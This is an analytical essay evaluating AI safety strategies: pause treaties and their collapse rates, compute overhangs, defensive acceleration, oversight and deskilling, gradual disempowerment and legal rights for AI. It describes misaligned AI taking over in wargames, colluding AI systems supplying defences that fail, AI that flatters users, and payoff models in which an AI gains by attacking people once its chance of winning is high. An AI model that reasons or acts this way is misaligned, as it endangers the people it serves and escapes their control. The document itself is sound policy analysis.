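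One commenter believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a thirty-year secret project would have to replace its hardware about five times while inspectors watched every chip factory.

### How long arms control agreements last

An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has an 86% chance of lasting 3 years, a 60% chance of lasting 10 and a 21% chance of lasting 30. Nobody can measure that yearly chance for an AI treaty, but past nuclear agreements give some idea of a realistic figure.

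| Agreement | Took effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START, between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | December 1994 | Expired on schedule after 15 years |
| New START, its replacement | February 2011 | Russia suspended its participation after 12 years; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 | The United States withdrew after a little over 2 years |
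| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

Alexander cites the first three agreements as reasons for haste. If Russia's suspension and the American withdrawal count as breakdowns, those three broke down twice in about 29 years of operation, or 7% a year. Adding the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Alexander doesn't mention, lowers the rate to about 2% a year. A treaty would have a 12% chance of lasting thirty years at the higher rate and a 50% chance at the lower one.

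Four famous treaties are too few for a reliable estimate, but they make 5% a year look reasonable. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives a slightly more pessimistic estimate, a chance of about 50% that the deal will dissolve or become significantly weaker before 2040. For a deal that starts in 2029, that is about 6% a year.

A treaty can also stay in force without achieving what a pause on AI requires. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. The treaty may still have kept many other countries from doing so, but MIRI's agreement would fail if even one country built a misaligned superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably reach the present frontier in a couple of years.

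Short gaps between agreements would also be more dangerous for AI than for nuclear weapons. After START expired in 2009, fourteen months passed before New START took effect. The United States and Russia couldn't have transformed their arsenals in that time, but an AI company close to an intelligence explosion might reach superintelligence.

Elections also threaten a deal. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after a change of president. A deal that ran from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive two American presidential elections, and a thirty-year deal would have to survive seven.

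The AI Futures Project has run about ten exercises in which players start by agreeing to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these go much better on average than exercises without a deal. But in about two of them, players restricted computing power without making research transparent, and learned little about alignment over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Games can't establish how likely this outcome is, but these two illustrate how a pause can fail even if it lasts for years.

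### If a slowdown breaks down

The computing power built up during Plan A could make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. The deal holds back better algorithms from about 2030, but the world keeps building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so 100 times more would make it about 25 times faster.

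| When the deal breaks down | Computing power compared with 2030 | How much faster the explosion is | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

By then, companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that the deal had forbidden them to use, and many more projects would have enough chips to try them. A country that suspected a rival of cheating would be tempted to cheat first.

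How much worse this makes things depends on the danger without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Forethought argues that Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

The 600-fold figure is probably too high because some steps take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips are available, as a commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out. If a tenth of a year's research can't be sped up, the explosion would take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. This weakens the objection, but governments would still have only weeks to respond.

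Plan A's proposed solution to this is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could destroy or seize them, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new data centres and return the race to roughly where it was before.

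Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because an attacker expects retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage China from punishing an American violation, because China would lose its own data centres too. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would otherwise soon rebuild the data centres. By the late 2030s, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. A government that took several days to decide might also act too late.

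*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes before countries resort to destroying data centres. Kokotajlo expects countries to use ordinary diplomacy, such as threats of tariffs, and to destroy data centres only if they fear something worse. He argues that if they chose not to destroy them, they would do so because they thought superintelligence was probably safe, and the world would still have gained several years of preparation. But they might also hold back because the economic cost was too high, even if they thought the danger was serious.

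Forethought proposes instead to ban new data centres and chip factories at first, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If this deal broke down, companies would need years to build the hardware for the fastest kind of explosion. Governments could also switch to Plan A's approach later by allowing more construction, whereas persuading them to destroy data centres they had already built would be very hard. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that new designs may be harder to understand than larger versions of old ones.

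Limits on computing power could plausibly slow AI progress for a long time. A commenter who worked on *AI 2040* for months thinks heavy restrictions could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if research on algorithms continued. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of tasks AI can complete.

Kokotajlo calls Forethought's alternative "very reasonable" but still prefers Plan A because people can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI cause more alignment problems than larger versions of familiar ones. Spare computing power could also make safe methods practical. If a safe method needs ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one, a world that is still building data centres can supply it within a year or two.

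*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, questions whether speed is the main source of risk. A fast intelligence explosion in 2040 could be safer than a slower one in 2030 if people use the slowdown to learn how to align AI. This seems right if the research goes well. But in the exercises where players learned little before a new administration lifted the limits, they faced the faster explosion without the extra knowledge.

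### The case for a longer pause

*AI 2040* also describes a more drastic option called Plan S, for "shutdown", a nearly complete halt with no fixed end. In a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, all major countries ban AI research, computer scientists come to regard it much as biologists regard human cloning, and progress becomes at least ten times slower. Even this would provide only limited time. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If Plan S began at the end of 2026 and made the remaining two years of progress take ten times as long, full automation would come at the end of 2046.

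According to the review, a ban and a taboo would probably not be enough to slow progress tenfold, and governments would likely need massive surveillance, probably with AI's help, because the line between ordinary software research and forbidden AI research would be unclear. MIRI's treaty resembles Plan S but is less restrictive, since it allows smaller training runs and is meant to leave useful, specialised AI alone.

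Supporters of a longer pause expect the world to become better prepared. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter hopes that in a hundred years the United States and China could be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Another wants to use the time to make people more intelligent, for example through genetic engineering, so that wiser people can decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo replies that raising the intelligence of whole populations would take at least 40 years, and that more intelligent people might build superintelligence faster.

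Plan S would also be harder to keep popular. Under Plan A, Americans would each receive a $45,000 dividend in 2032 from AI-driven growth. Plan S offers nothing comparable, and it would postpone the medical advances that make delay so harmful in Bostrom's calculations.

Kokotajlo would favour something much closer to Plan S if stable deals lasting decades were possible. That condition is hard to meet, because for a treaty to have an 80% chance of lasting thirty years, its yearly chance of collapse would have to be below 0.75%, about a third of the lowest rate suggested by the nuclear agreements.

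One way around this is to make a collapse less dangerous. A defender of the longer pause proposes destroying many existing AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the deal collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI again might take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to revive the agreement. If rebuilding takes 15 years and the deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, superintelligence could arrive within 30 years only if the deal collapsed in the first 15. The chance of avoiding that is 46%, compared with a 21% chance that the deal lasts all 30 years, even if nobody revives the agreement.

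Kokotajlo thinks this version could be as good as Plan A or better, but worries about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage in a world full of AI, but might give it a large advantage if everyone else had given up their chips. The proposal's defender thinks there is a more than 70% chance that spies would discover such a project, and expects that countries willing to destroy their own chip factories would then be willing to bomb it.

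## Testing plans that need defences to spread before dangerous capabilities do

Plans built on defence are meant to work even if governments never agree to a pause, or somebody hides enough chips to get around one. They accept that dangerous AI capabilities will spread, but rely on each one appearing first in a few closed models, so that hospitals, power companies and governments can protect themselves before everyone else gets it. At present these institutions usually have months to do this, but some of the defences could take decades to reach everyone who needs them.

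### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was replying to proposals to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely.

Toner objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. The best models need more computing power every year, so governments can track who is able to build them. But a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

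The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it is widely available. Better forecasting therefore lengthens it at one end, and delaying open release lengthens it at the other. In the meantime, Toner suggests, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help infrastructure companies rework their security. The calculation is simple:

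years exposed = years to spread the defence − (years of warning + years before the capability is widely available)

Open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones in cyberattack skills. If defenders also get a year's warning, they have 18 months to prepare. A defence that takes a year to spread would be in place six months early, but one that takes ten years would leave people exposed for eight and a half years. Delaying open release by another six months would shorten that to eight years.

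Anthropic's Project Glasswing tried to use a buffer by giving defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who scanned their own software for security holes, and Anthropic expanded it in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The partners' head start lasted about five months, until Zhipu AI released its open-weight model.

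Toner warns that the strategy may fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer at once. Toner doesn't extend the argument to AI takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### Defensive acceleration

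Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up the development of defences. His essay *My techno-optimism* proposed favouring technologies that help defenders more than attackers (Fortune, 2023), an approach that became known as defensive acceleration, or d/acc. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) gives examples of such technologies, from the satellite internet service Starlink to new kinds of vaccine.

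*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) objects that the *AI 2027* scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In the scenario's worst ending, an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin thinks that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, rapid testing threefold, and stronger immune defences by another factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction.

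In a population with no immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 15 others. An 18-fold reduction brings this to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. But Buterin's figures assume that the defences are nearly everywhere. If half the transmission happens in buildings without clean air, the fourfold reduction from better air falls to 1.6-fold and the total reduction to about sevenfold. Each measles case would then infect two others, enough for an epidemic. A disease that normally spreads to three people would still die out, so half-finished defences could stop many pandemics, though not the most contagious ones.

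Buterin also expects defenders to eventually win in cybersecurity, because developers will be able to find all the important bugs before releasing their code. Until then, an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug finder would have the advantage.

The obvious objection is that nobody can install all these defences by 2030. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by then, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings. That is a fair answer to *AI 2027*, but it doesn't apply if AI is superhuman at software while buildings still take years to refit. His reply also requires the second-strongest AI to be on humanity's side. Critics point out that if the best AI systems cooperate, they could supply defences that don't work.

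Buterin and Toner disagree about how far capabilities should spread. Toner favours keeping frontier models private for a while. Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, so he wants AI to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power, though he would also slow superintelligence. Who is right depends partly on whether defenders start using a newly available model faster than attackers do.

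### How much protection partial coverage gives

Let p be the share of actors who have a defence. How much safety this provides depends on who has to have it.

Good brakes make a car safer whatever other drivers have, so the share of drivers protected equals the share who have good brakes, p. But a thief can steal a confidential message from either the sender's device or the recipient's, so both must be secure. If people communicate at random, the share of safe pairs is p², which is only 25% at 50% adoption. With masks that block infection in either direction, one mask per pair is enough, and the share of safe pairs is 1 − (1 − p)².

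The hardest case is a defence that fails if even one actor lacks it. Someone who wants to order dangerous DNA needs only one supplier that doesn't screen its customers. If each of n suppliers independently screens with probability p, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ.

| Who needs the defence | 50% coverage | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each actor, for its own safety | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Either member of a pair | 75% | 99% | 99.99% |
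| Both members of a pair | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| All of 100 suppliers | Almost 0% | 0.003% | 37% |

If a defence works only when both members of a pair have it, early adopters gain little. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% makes another 3% of pairs safe, while raising it from 80% to 90% makes another 17% safe. People therefore have the least reason to adopt such a defence when few others have it and new users matter most, unless a government or a large supplier acts for them.

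In the last row, 99% coverage still fails more often than not, and attackers will look for a supplier that isn't covered. A law that binds every supplier can work much better than letting each supplier choose, but only if it reaches suppliers in every country.

### Replacing every car on the road

Safety features in American cars show how long nearly full coverage can take, even for popular technology. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research group that studies insurance data, estimates when 95% of registered vehicles will have each feature. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) gives these dates:

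| Feature | First model year | Share of vehicles in 2023 | Expected to reach 95% | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% | 2034 | 39 |
| Lane departure warning | 2005 | 28% | 2045 | 40 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 | 39 |
| Automatic braking that detects pedestrians | 2011 | 21% | 2046 | 35 |

(The figures for stability control include vehicles on which it was only an option.)

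Safety features spread slowly mainly because old cars stay on the road. The United States has required stability control on new light vehicles since September 2011, and by 2017 every new model had it, but HLDI expects another 17 years to pass before 95% of vehicles do. A mandate can shorten the delay, but HLDI (2015) estimated that requiring a feature on 2016 models would bring the 95% date forward by at most six years.

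The forecasts can be too optimistic. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, HLDI once expected stability control to take 34 years to spread, but now expects it to take 39.

Drivers benefit before coverage reaches 95%, though. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that cars with the most basic bundle of driver-assistance features had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and cars with the fullest bundle had 39% fewer. If 28% of cars have a feature that prevents 13% of such claims, the total falls by about 4%, a small gain that comes decades before the rollout ends.

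Cars are a better comparison for ventilation systems, medical devices and factory controllers, which owners keep for many years and may be unable to update, than for web browsers. A browser's maker can update it overnight, so comparing it to a car is too pessimistic.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Software fixes can spread quickly, but each one depends on several steps. Somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and report it. The program's maintainers then write and release a fix, and users install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

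In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck reports that Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Some findings are also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports weren't vulnerabilities.

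Much of the delay behind these figures probably came before maintainers had anything to fix. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that by September only 2,736 of the 26,153 findings had reached Anthropic's disclosure ledger, so the figures don't mean that maintainers ignored more than 99% of what Anthropic told them. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may have quietly fixed many flaws in their own products.

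More checking before anyone sends a report would help. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Large companies can also do the repairs themselves. IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, but they haven't disclosed which libraries or how serious the flaws were (Pogorelec, 2026, *Java library vulnerabilities*).

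AI can write fixes too, but about half of them fail, according to the title of Bressers' podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026), which is about research Hoodlet co-authored. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), another episode, covers fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Finding these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. Attackers can look for these gaps too, and the published fix shows them where the vulnerability is.

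Organisations may not install a fix even when it is free and urgent. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had been secretly exploiting. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

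The NotPetya attack used the flaw again in late June, more than three months after the fix. After entering a company through one unpatched computer, it could steal passwords and use them to reach patched ones. The security of a company on one network therefore depended on every machine, as in the bottom row of the coverage table.

### Proving that code is safe

Formal verification lets developers prove that a program has no security holes of certain kinds, instead of patching holes one at a time. A computer checks a mathematical proof about the program. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can now do the slowest part of the work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, whereas in October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced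 with its partner Theorem.

Many libraries already had tests that feed a program large numbers of inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned these tests into precise mathematical statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a common library for reading data files.

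The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V chips, while most phones, laptops and servers use other kinds. Users of those machines can benefit from the bug fixes, but the proofs don't automatically apply to their machines. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also explains that a proof covers only its own model and specification. For example, a library proven never to crash might still give the wrong person access to a file.

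Large programs take longer. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to write proofs about the program that runs most Python code. The work has covered 16% of the program so far and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash the program or corrupt memory.

None of these counts measures how many users are safer. The 123 are libraries with proofs, and VulnCheck's 217 are fixes by maintainers. Neither figure counts the computers running the corrected versions. A library such as libexpat is built into many other products, and customers can't get a new version until the makers of those products adopt it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* therefore recommends verifying small, widely used programs with "concrete plans for adoption", alongside other measures that work sooner.

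### Defences that help before everyone has them

Planners who expect a short buffer should start with defences that work even when few people have adopted them. Backups and recovery plans protect a hospital even if other hospitals have none. Protecting a few important actors first can also work. Buterin admits that universal protection against AI persuasion is unlikely on *AI 2027*'s schedule, and suggests giving politicians, civil servants and key company staff AI tools that help them spot manipulation. A supplier can also protect thousands of customers at once by updating their systems automatically.

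Buterin also argues that partial defences can deter attacks. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it might not attack if the attack would probably only partly succeed. The argument is much weaker for a terrorist group, which might be satisfied with killing a million people instead of a billion.

The transition's length affects these plans differently from plans that depend on a lead. Suppose a defence follows a logistic curve and takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% coverage. A six-month buffer raises coverage from 10% to only 12%, and three years raises it to 29%. If a pair is safe only when both members have the defence, 8% of pairs are safe after three years, 81% after ten, and almost all after thirty. Buterin accordingly thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty.

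That advantage depends on surviving the early years, and on the threat not changing while the defence spreads. If a new dangerous capability appears every year and each needs its own defence that takes ten years to roll out, about ten rollouts will be unfinished at any time. Old defences also need upkeep. The United States used up much of its emergency stock of respirator masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't fully replaced them when covid arrived eleven years later.

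Defences that work against many threats avoid some of this. Toner, who claims no expertise in biosecurity, mentions a universal flu vaccine and antivirals that work against many viruses as illustrations, not recommendations. Clean indoor air has the same advantage, because a country that spends fifteen years improving its ventilation doesn't have to start again when somebody designs a new virus.

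## Testing plans that keep people in charge alongside AI

Even when everyone has good defences, somebody has to notice when an AI system is wrong and be able to overrule it. Many plans give people this role indefinitely. These plans have an official approve the system's decisions, keep the final say over governments and companies with voters and owners, or use the law to give people and AI systems reasons to leave each other in peace.

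Plan A in *AI 2040* leads to a handover, but under these plans people and AI are meant to coexist indefinitely. People therefore have to stay competent, needed and strong enough to enforce their decisions for as long as capable AI exists.

### The duty to keep a person watching

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence.

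Nobody has to comply with the duty yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the new schedule the most important practical change.

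Even if a law gives people the power to intervene, they may not notice when they should use it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

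A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The developer site Hyrax reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If a person reviewed only the commands the classifier let through and caught 13.6% of those, the combined rate would rise from 89% to 90.5%. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to a stream of small ones.

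### When the machine is wrong

Doctors can also stop checking AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Real systems make far fewer mistakes, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the fall in ordinary practice may be much smaller.

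An AI system can also mislead people by failing to raise an alarm. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed. Their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Training may not prevent such mistakes. In one trial, wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it couldn't measure how much the course helped.

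If hospitals refused to use AI in order to keep doctors alert, they would miss cancers that it could help them find now. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

Better AI can make oversight harder because overseers get less practice at catching mistakes. Suppose a doctor checks 20 AI decisions a day. If 1 in 100 is wrong, the doctor sees a mistake about once a week. If 1 in 10,000 is wrong, the doctor sees one about every two years, and will probably have stopped expecting it.

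### Do people lose the skill itself?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after.

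The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they had learned the skill long before AI arrived. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly less serious growths.

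This study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that other factors might have influenced the results.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

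| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies used different AI systems and measured different things. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it.

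AI might help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study had only six doctors.

A three-month study can measure whether an expert gets careless. But none of these studies can show what happens over decades, including whether a profession can still produce experts, because nearly everyone in them trained in a profession whose members still knew how to work without AI. Suppose careers last 35 years and hospitals replace retiring doctors at a steady rate. Three years after AI arrives, 9% of doctors will have started their careers since it arrived. That share will rise to 29% after ten years and 86% after thirty. By then, most of the people teaching new doctors will have trained with AI too.

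### What chess players lost

In chess, people kept their skill but stopped being useful as partners to computers. After IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which people played with help from computers. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were unusually good at deciding which program to trust.

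As the programs improved, a human partner found fewer moves to correct. A person who overrules one of today's best programs is usually making a mistake. The advantage of human-machine teams lasted perhaps ten to twenty years. Yet top players now train with these programs and may well be better than any earlier generation.

Medicine may be starting to follow this pattern. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used only six cases and no real patients. If the pattern holds in practice, a hospital could improve its average results by removing the doctor. It would then need another reason to keep a doctor involved, such as protection against rare disasters.

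### How people could lose influence without a takeover

People can only act on what they notice if they still have power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose it permanently without any AI system planning a takeover. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
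2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
3. AI that replaces human work and thought weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. For example, companies can use their wealth to change laws, and the new laws can make them richer.
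6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive.

Wages are a large part of people's power. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, most people lose their income and their power to strike. Companies and students may also stop investing in human skills before AI can fully replace human workers, which would make the replacement come sooner.

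Governments depend on people for taxes and staff. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, but AI systems that replaced them might not. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relied on AI instead of people to an oil state, which can pay its supporters without taxing its citizens and so has less reason to listen to the public. Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that killed all its followers would once have died with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

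Using one system to repair another can make the problem worse. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people become more dependent on the government at a time when it needs them less.

The early stages could look like success, with fast growth, low crime and efficient public services. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. It also cautions that deferring to AI is not in itself a loss of power. People already defer to doctors and lawyers and can usually change their minds.

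*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a useful test. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. If a government lets AI write its budget, its people aren't permanently disempowered as long as voters can still elect someone who will stop the practice and officials can still write a budget themselves.

### Owners, rulers and public resistance

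Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the economy. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. Human owners would also have the money to decide what culture gets made.

Most people own little capital, so Davidson expects power to concentrate among a few people. The leaders of the largest AI companies and most powerful states could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to coordinate. Davidson guesses that a world where AI is aligned but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

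The objection is strong against the claim that everyone loses power, but it is little comfort to people who aren't owners. Owners can also keep formal ownership after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king can't decide how to spend it. But British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so they are a poor example of losing control quietly and gradually.

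Relying on property also becomes riskier in an automated economy than it is today, because people who lose their savings may not be able to earn more by working.

Davidson also describes how the argument could succeed. Around twenty companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own aims, while those who want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. No AI system seeks power in this scenario, but it depends on developers spending years selling AI that isn't fully truthful, even though capable AI could help fix the problem.

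In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance, such as strikes, political movements and changes of opinion, that could reverse the trend. People also respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, and fear of losing power to AI could likewise cause an upheaval before AI takes that power.

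This makes a smooth thirty-year decline less likely, but it doesn't make coexistence safe. Jedlička expects major social conflict, which could lead to better laws or to a government that uses AI to suppress its opponents. Resistance is more likely to succeed while companies and armies still need people.

### Trade and legal rights

Another group of plans would rely on self-interest to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask how the law could prevent conflict with capable AI systems whose goals differ from ours. They start with a simple model in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Higher numbers are better:

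| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. They therefore both attack and get 1,000, though they could have had 3,000 each.

Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't help much, because they already expect people to shut them down. Basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, might help a little. Suppose that when people exploit AI systems and the systems obey, these protections shift 1,500 of the payoff from people to the systems. The systems then get 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and people get 3,500.

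But this peace is fragile. If a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer can work, because giving AI more than 1,000 leaves people with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AI alone. People would also be tempted to withdraw protections that cost them money. If they expected AI to become stronger, they might attack while they could still win.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Humans and AI systems would then profit from each other's survival, and many small trades would give both a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from continued trade also avoid the incentive to attack a rising power early, but they concede that these rights "are not a panacea".

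A long period of coexistence could weaken this protection if AI becomes much stronger. Suppose peace is worth 3,000 to an AI system, a successful attack 5,000 and a failed attack nothing. The system does better by attacking once its chance of success is above 60%. If trade raises the value of peace to 4,500, the threshold rises to 90%. This helps a lot while the two sides are fairly evenly matched, but an AI system almost certain to win would still gain by attacking.

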